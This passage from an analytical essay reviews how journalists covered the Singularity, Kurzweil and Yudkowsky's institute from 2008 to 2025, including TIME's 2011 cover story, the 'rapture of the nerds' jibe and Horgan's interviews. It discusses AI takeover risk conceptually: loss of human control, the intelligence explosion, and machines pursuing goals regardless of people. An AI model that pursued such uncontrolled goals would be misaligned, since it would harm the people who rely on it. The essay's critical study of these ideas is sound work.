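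The finding about fear is based on little data. The workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if only one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the accepted labels were wrong. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, using a program trained on the Times labels, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to one newspaper.

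The count shows less about the kind of fear. Its definition of losing control uses Skynet, the computer in the "Terminator" films, as an example, so a joke about the film and a careful account of Yudkowsky's argument would score the same. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the growing fear with the second paragraph of Markoff's July article, which is about whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The article reports a few paragraphs later that the experts mostly discounted superintelligence, but workers who read one paragraph at a time could not take that into account.

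### NPR, January 2011

In January 2011 NPR, the American public radio network, ran Martin Kaste's *The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?*, which opened with the danger and spent most of its time on the institute. Someone who knew the subject only from Kaste's story would have associated the Singularity with a threat and a group of people trying to do something about it, rather than with the long life and expensive course that someone who had read only Vance would have had in mind.

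Kaste (2025) returned to the subject in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reporting on Nate Soares, co-author of the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and president of MIRI, as the institute was by then called. The warning had changed little in fourteen years, but those who gave it had a new reason for alarm. They argued that machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, had made it harder to work out how to align AI with human interests.

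### TIME's cover story, February 2011

A month after the NPR broadcast, TIME (2011), the most prominent outlet to cover the subject, ran a cover story by Lev Grossman. He is not the Grossman who covered the 2008 Summit for the Guardian. The story appeared online on 10 February and in the issue of 21 February. The contents page of TIME's Asian edition lists it as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

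The article opens in 1965, when Kurzweil, then 17, played a piano piece on the game show "I've Got a Secret." His secret was that a computer he had built had composed it. Lev Grossman treats this as an early case of a machine doing something that people had reserved for themselves. He then argues that computers are getting faster at an increasing rate, so they might one day match human intelligence, after which they would take over their own development. The weak step is from speed to intelligence, since a faster computer still needs a program that thinks, a difficulty Grossman returns to much later in the article.

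He writes that people might then merge with the machines, live much longer with their help, or move into computers as software, or that the computers might "turn on humanity and annihilate us". The last possibility, like Vassar's remark about robots at the 2010 reception, suggests machines that become hostile.

Lev Grossman asks readers who find all this absurd to withhold judgment. He writes that the Singularity is "not a fringe idea" but a serious hypothesis, and no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The comparison is too generous, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right and correct their methods, and nobody has had that chance with a Singularity. His first evidence that the idea is serious is that people are spending a lot of money on it, including Google's support for Singularity University. The spending shows that rich and able people were interested,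 but it isn't a reason to think they were right.

The TIME article then quotes I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion, ending with the line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. It omits the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition states the problem the institute was working on.

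Lev Grossman then turns to Kurzweil's curves. Kurzweil plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy and found that it doubled every couple of years, a trend that held steady back to 1900. Grossman explains this clearly, but his figures are not quite consistent. A doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies computing power per dollar by about a million. Near the end, he repeats Kurzweil's comparison of a mobile phone with the computer he used at MIT 40 years earlier. The phone costs a millionth as much and is a thousand times more powerful, so computing power per dollar rose by a factor of a billion, which implies a doubling every 16 months. Grossman then invites readers to project the change forward another 40 years, over which the two rates give answers that differ a thousandfold.

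Singularitarians, he writes, form a movement with a shared worldview, though "not all of them are Kurzweilians". He does not explain what the others think. He introduces the institute as existing "in addition to" Singularity University and names Thiel as an adviser, but the paragraph does not explain what the institute is for. He then moves on to the Summit, and describes the atmosphere at the 2010 meeting as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention", with an expert on parrots, a talking android and pamphlets about floating cities. That is probably a fair description of the corridors. Yudkowsky was on the programme of that meeting, but the article does not name him.

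The article's six paragraphs on life extension cover an experiment in which Harvard researchers reversed signs of ageing in mice, and the views of Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who compares the body to a vintage car that an owner can keep repairing. Kurzweil aimed to stay alive until superintelligent machines could solve the rest of the problem. The article says only that he and many others "take seriously" the idea that people now alive may never have to die, but the cover gave a date for human immortality.

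The objections come next, and the most detailed is from Dennis Bray, a biologist who had spoken at the Summit. Bray argued that the molecules in a living cell can take up a huge number of different states, giving the cell an almost unlimited capacity to store information about its past and prepare for the future. Lev Grossman concludes that the ones and zeros of a computer look crude beside this. But a large number of states does not set cells apart, since three hundred on-off switches have more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bray's argument works better as a warning that biologists do not yet know which of those states matter, so a faithful copy of a brain could be much further off than Kurzweil thought. It is less relevant to the institute's warning, which does not depend on a machine reaching high ability by copying the brain.

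Friendliness comes up about three quarters of the way through, in a paragraph on risk. Kurzweil admits that nobody can know what an advanced AI would choose to do, and that it "might not feel like competing with us for resources". One sentence then describes the institute's goal as making sure both that AI develops and that it is friendly. This is accurate, and better than most newspapers managed, because it makes clear that the institute was not against AI. But the article doesn't explain "friendly", and its next sentence compares AI to a superior life form let loose in the biosphere. An invading species arrives with its own drives, whereas people would design an AI, and the institute's whole programme depended on that difference. Omohundro had also argued at the 2007 Summit that a machine would seek resources for almost any goal, regardless of what it felt like doing.

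The article then discusses whether governments should ban the technology. Kurzweil replies that a ban would need a totalitarian system and would drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists. The article does not return to the institute's proposal to solve the problem of goals before anyone builds the machine, which is an alternative to both a ban and carrying on as before.

The article also includes Kurzweil's reply to Bray. He challenges biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model, and says his critics underestimate exponential growth. Nobody in the article names one, so the challenge is a fair reply to the claim that a thinking machine is impossible, but it leaves open whether scientists will understand the brain on his schedule. Lev Grossman ends by praising the Singularitarians for taking the long view, and writes that even if they are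 "dead wrong about the future", they are right about the present.

The article is about fifty paragraphs long and discusses the institute in one paragraph and one later sentence. The main dissenter is a biologist who doubts that computers can match living cells. Nobody in the article argues that computers might succeed and that their success would be the problem.

### Replies to the cover story

The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011), published the same day as the story, called it articulate but found nothing new in it for people who had been paying attention, and objected that it "doesn't explore the pessimist view". The reviewer suspected that fear would have spoiled the inspiring effect. The review named Vassar as a leading pessimist, but credited him with expecting machines to enslave people and use their brains for computation, as in the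 film "The Matrix". It also urged researchers to create friendly AI, which it explained as machines "built with good intentions", though the designers of the paperclip maker might have had good intentions too.

Other outlets discussed Kurzweil's predictions or the promise of immortality. *TIME's report on our robotic future*, in The Week, reduced the article to Kurzweil's five most extreme predictions. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, welcomed the "prominent and generally favorable coverage". *Of human value*, a column at Catholic News Agency, called the Singularity the latest form of a recurring blasphemy, that man will one day be greater than God.

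The magazine's readers responded in much the same way. On 14 March TIME (2011) printed ten letters about the story. Several correspondents insisted that a computer could never have a soul, emotions or consciousness. Two were more worried about the environment. One thought people might destroy their habitat before Kurzweil's future arrived, and the other feared that sustainable farming would lag behind fast-growing technology. A reader in Dublin accepted the evidence for Moore's law but saw no path from computing power to self-awareness, and accused the magazine of wasting his time on magic. Editors choose which letters to print, so these ten are weak evidence of what readers thought. Still, no correspondent mentioned the institute or asked whether the machines would be safe. A man in Scotland came closest. He looked forward to the Singularity and hoped that someone could "program some humility"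 into the computer.

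## Critics, mockery and the replies of the people covered

The most common joke about the Singularity was that it was "the rapture of the nerds." Some Protestant churches teach that Christ will lift believers bodily to heaven in the Rapture, and the joke is that computer enthusiasts expect a machine to do the same for them.

### The rapture of the nerds

Writers usually credit the phrase to the Scottish science fiction author Ken MacLeod. SF Encyclopedia quotes a character in his novel "The Cassini Division" (1998) who calls the event "the Rapture for nerds". But MacLeod may not have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the two writers' novel "The Rapture of the Nerds", Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. The novelists treated the idea more gently than the journalists who borrowed the joke. The nerds in MacLeod's novel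 turn out to be right, Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and Doctorow had spoken at the first Summit.

IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. The opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, attributes the nickname "rapture of the geeks" to the human wish to escape death. The essayist asks why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He then gives better reasons, including a weak grasp of neuroscience and a forecast period "so conveniently short" that the forecasters can hope to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, made the same point about timing in a New York Times passage that a reader copied into the Stross discussion. He said people who predict utopia "always predict that it is going to happen before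 they die".

The comparison fits much of what Kurzweil said. He promised an end to death and expected to bring back the dead. He would be 97 in 2045, so he could reach his Singularity only if medicine improved roughly as he predicted. He also thought the Singularity would come whatever anyone did. The comparison fits less well where he offered data and dates, since Zimmer could check those and find some wrong.

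The comparison alone does not show that Kurzweil is wrong. If he believes the Singularity will come in 2045 because he does not want to die, readers should give his confidence less weight and examine his curves more closely, but the curves could still be right. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. That history could explain why the belief spread where it did, but it does not show whether anyone can build the machines. Geraci also names IEEE Spectrum among the publications that had spread the belief, although the magazine had opened its special report by mocking it.

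The Spectrum essayist conceded more to the institute than he or she may have realised. The essayist treats the brain as a very powerful computer and a conscious machine as "a matter of time". He or she admits that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", but examines none of them and leaves the possibility that machines might harm people to science fiction writers. The rest of the issue was broader. According to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a MetaFilter post, it included the economist Robin Hanson on the economics of the Singularity, Vinge on how to spot its approach, and a who's-who poster.

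### John Horgan's mistake

John Horgan, who wrote about consciousness for the same issue, put the religious charge to Yudkowsky directly in a 2008 interview on Bloggingheads.tv, a site for video conversations. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the interview "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil, and wrote that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower". The admission introduced a second interview, conducted by email, which MIRI announced in March 2016 in *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

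This is the clearest case of a journalist conflating the two men, because the journalist himself identified the error. Yudkowsky had publicly set out their disagreement six years before the first interview, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He described asking Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the answer bizarre, and it is odd, since researchers that fast ought to make technology improve faster than Moore's law predicts.

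Yudkowsky's second complaint matters more for the comparison with religion. He thought Kurzweil wanted to show that the Singularity was inevitable and good, and so saw any suggestion that people could improve their chances as a hole in the argument, because if effort could help, things might go wrong without it. Yudkowsky called the model "wrong enough that I cannot ethically help spread it". He did expect some benefit from Kurzweil's fame, because people who learned the word "Singularity" from Kurzweil might search for it and find the Singularity Institute. The institute later put Kurzweil on the programme of every Summit, so Horgan had some basis for his assumption in 2008, though it was careless.

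After the interview, a reader of Yudkowsky's blog told him that Horgan was "a sloppy thinker" but had got the better of him, and advised him to find an answer to the charge of apocalyptic religion, since he would hear it again. That November, Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the same site. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post that linked to the video, covers, among other topics, whether people are machines and Yudkowsky's defence of the "ideology" of AI research.

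Horgan criticized the Singularity again in 2010 in *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post responding to Vance's article in the Times. He called the Singularity a "cult" and the 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". He wrote that believers squabbled over the details, but "All the predictions entail superintelligence and immortality." The prediction of an intelligence explosion does not entail immortality, because the explosion could kill everyone. Horgan had already interviewed one of the idea's main proponents when he wrote the post.

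Horgan's best objection in the post was to Kurzweil's argument that the brain is much simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it. He was right to resist Kurzweil's inference, because a short set of instructions can have results that are very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out perfect play from them. Horgan then weakened his case by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was only selling books and health supplements.

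Horgan also remarked that he knew intelligent Catholics and Buddhists, and that their intelligence did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the Singularity seriously because rich and clever people do. But the same reasoning weakens Horgan's case against the idea, because embarrassing believers are also poor evidence that a claim is false.

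### Why the comparison does not reach the intelligence explosion

In 2016, when Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will be escapist whatever the facts about computer science are, so the presence of escapists among the enthusiasts is very weak evidence about those facts.

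In an invented example, escapists have a 95 percent chance of gathering around the idea if an intelligence explosion is impossible and a 90 percent chance if it is possible. Someone who began at even odds and then met these escapists should lower their confidence that an explosion is possible from 50 percent to just under 49. To weaken the idea substantially, a critic would have to show that escapists are much rarer around true ideas than around false ones.

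The outcome depends on the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. In the interview he offered indirect evidence that this number could exceed one. Progress in computer chess did not show diminishing returns after programs passed the human level, which counts against the view that human designers cannot build a machine that surpasses them. Human brains are not vastly bigger than chimpanzee brains, so evolution did not need exponentially more tissue to get from one to the other. Signals in the brain travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, so human hardware is unlikely to be near any physical limit.

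This evidence is inconclusive. People improved the chess programs, so the record does not show whether a program could improve itself, and the returns that evolution got on the way up to human intelligence may not continue above it. Yudkowsky said that it was "not a simple debate" and described conditions under which his institute's work would prove unnecessary. For example, self-improvement might fizzle out, or the methods that engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs might also work on stronger ones. Horgan could have argued for either possibility without taking a view on anyone's fear of death.

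In the interview, Yudkowsky also listed his differences from Kurzweil. He did not think anyone could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because AI is a software problem. He doubted that the first superhuman intelligence would come from people merging with machines or from copying the brain, and he did not expect a good outcome by default. He had given up the word "Singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings. Horgan nevertheless went on to ask whether Yudkowsky had a shot at becoming a "superintelligent cyborg". Yudkowsky replied that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, and asked why Horgan had added "cyborg".

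### Journalists on the programme

Horgan had appeared at the Summit he mocked, and other journalists also took part in the Summits. According to MIRI's session lists, Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, debated Kurzweil in 2008, and Bob Pisani of the business channel CNBC spoke with Vinge on stage at the same meeting. Gary Wolf of Wired spoke in 2009, and Zimmer gave a talk called "Our Viral Future" in 2012.

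Two of these journalists showed little sign of holding back out of gratitude for an invitation or hope of another. Horgan ridiculed the conference less than two years after speaking there, and he told his readers that he had taken part. Zimmer published his criticism of Kurzweil's medical predictions in 2010, and the organisers invited him anyway. Enthusiasts seem to have liked having a critic to argue with. Nikola Danaylov's *John Horgan On The End Of Science* records that he had Horgan on his podcast about the Singularity in October 2010, some months after the "cult" post.

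The invitations may have influenced which argument the critics had. The organisers set Horgan and Zorpette against Kurzweil in a year when Yudkowsky was not speaking, and Horgan's 2010 post was again about Kurzweil.

### The New York Observer, July 2012

Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, met in person in several cities and called themselves rationalists. In July 2012 the New York Observer, a weekly newspaper, put the New York group on its cover. The headline began "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", a play on a New Testament verse, but the article focused mainly on the group's eccentricity and dwelt on the private lives of the people in it. An article of this kind can accurately describe the people who hold a view without explaining why they hold it.

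Readers of LessWrong disagreed about how bad the article was. The member who started the discussion thought that it misrepresented the community and certainly did not match the groups in Toronto and Waterloo. Others called it gossip. One complained that the reporter had come to a private party, which the hosts had announced on a semi-public mailing list, and had talked to guests without telling them her profession. Only people the article covered made that complaint, and the reporter might have described the evening differently. If the complaint is accurate, the guests had reason to feel misled, but that would not make her article untrue.

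Another reader thought the critics were missing how respectful it was that "almost nothing in the piece is false", which he considered remarkable for light journalism about anything. Someone else was relieved that the press had categorized the group as risqué rather than "nutjob". The two camps were partly talking about different things, since a reporter can quote everyone correctly and still mock them through her choice of quotations. One of the angrier readers accused this reporter of doing so.

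Yudkowsky called the article tabloid reporting and removed the link to it to avoid rewarding the newspaper with publicity. He let the member who had posted the link restore it, and the member did, adding a tag so that search engines would not count it. The removal made at least one reader curious enough to find the article. That reader had also seen a newcomer say that the article had brought them to the site.

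Yudkowsky had already written about a reporter who did what he considered a hatchet job on him. He had assumed that hatchet jobs required malice, and was shocked to find that a journalist might do one "just because it was a cliche". His explanation also fits Horgan's first interview, where Horgan did damage by relying on a stock story about Kurzweil's followers, without apparent ill will.

### Later coverage

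The reporter David Kushner visited Kurzweil in 2008 for a profile in Rolling Stone. In *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids* (2023), written for the same magazine, he said that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had "come to personify the promise and perils" of AI. He gave each of them a long section and asked which was right. He thought that ChatGPT had made both sets of predictions sound less crazy.

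Kushner's article in Rolling Stone included the explanation that TIME's cover story had left out. It described the paperclip machine and quoted Yudkowsky on why an AI pursuing some goal would not necessarily stop to spare anything beautiful in its way. Kurzweil, pressed to name a risk, described a more intelligent enemy that "doesn't like you". Some of the old confusion remained in the article, which said that Yudkowsky launched the institute to hasten AI "along with Kurzweil and the Immortals", though Kurzweil had no part in founding it.

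Kushner also used religious language. He called Kurzweil's future the "Techno Rapture" and quoted Lanier, who had once told him that the Singularity was a new religion, with a Messiah, a heaven on Earth and an Armageddon. Because this comparison includes both heaven and Armageddon, it fits any forecast of great change, hopeful or fearful, and cannot help anyone choose between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. It may fit Yudkowsky best at 21, when he wrote that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity" and trusted that a sufficiently intelligent mind would know the right thing to do. He told Kushner that by 2003 he had decided he was wrong.

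TIME, whose cover story had not named Yudkowsky, published an article by him on 29 March 2023. Its author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field" of AI alignment. More than a thousand technologists had just called for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and asked for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. His view of what governments could do had changed a good deal since 2016, when he told Horgan he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for long.

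The word "cult" appeared again in 2025, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in Asterisk, a magazine close to the rationalists. It is about why some small groups in and around the community mistreated their members. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knew people from several such groups, said that members of the same organisation could have very different experiences, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. This use of the word is more serious than Horgan's, and former members can give evidence about it. But how a group treats its members doesn't show whether it is right about AI and the intelligence explosion.

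The same magazine has looked back more fondly at the community's early blogs. Asterisk's *rat traps* describes them as a writing culture somewhere near the academic and economics blogs of the time, and counts Muehlhauser among the bloggers. They wrote about decision theory and the philosophy of language and were "fond of tidy taxonomies", a description that would fit Yudkowsky's three schools of the Singularity.
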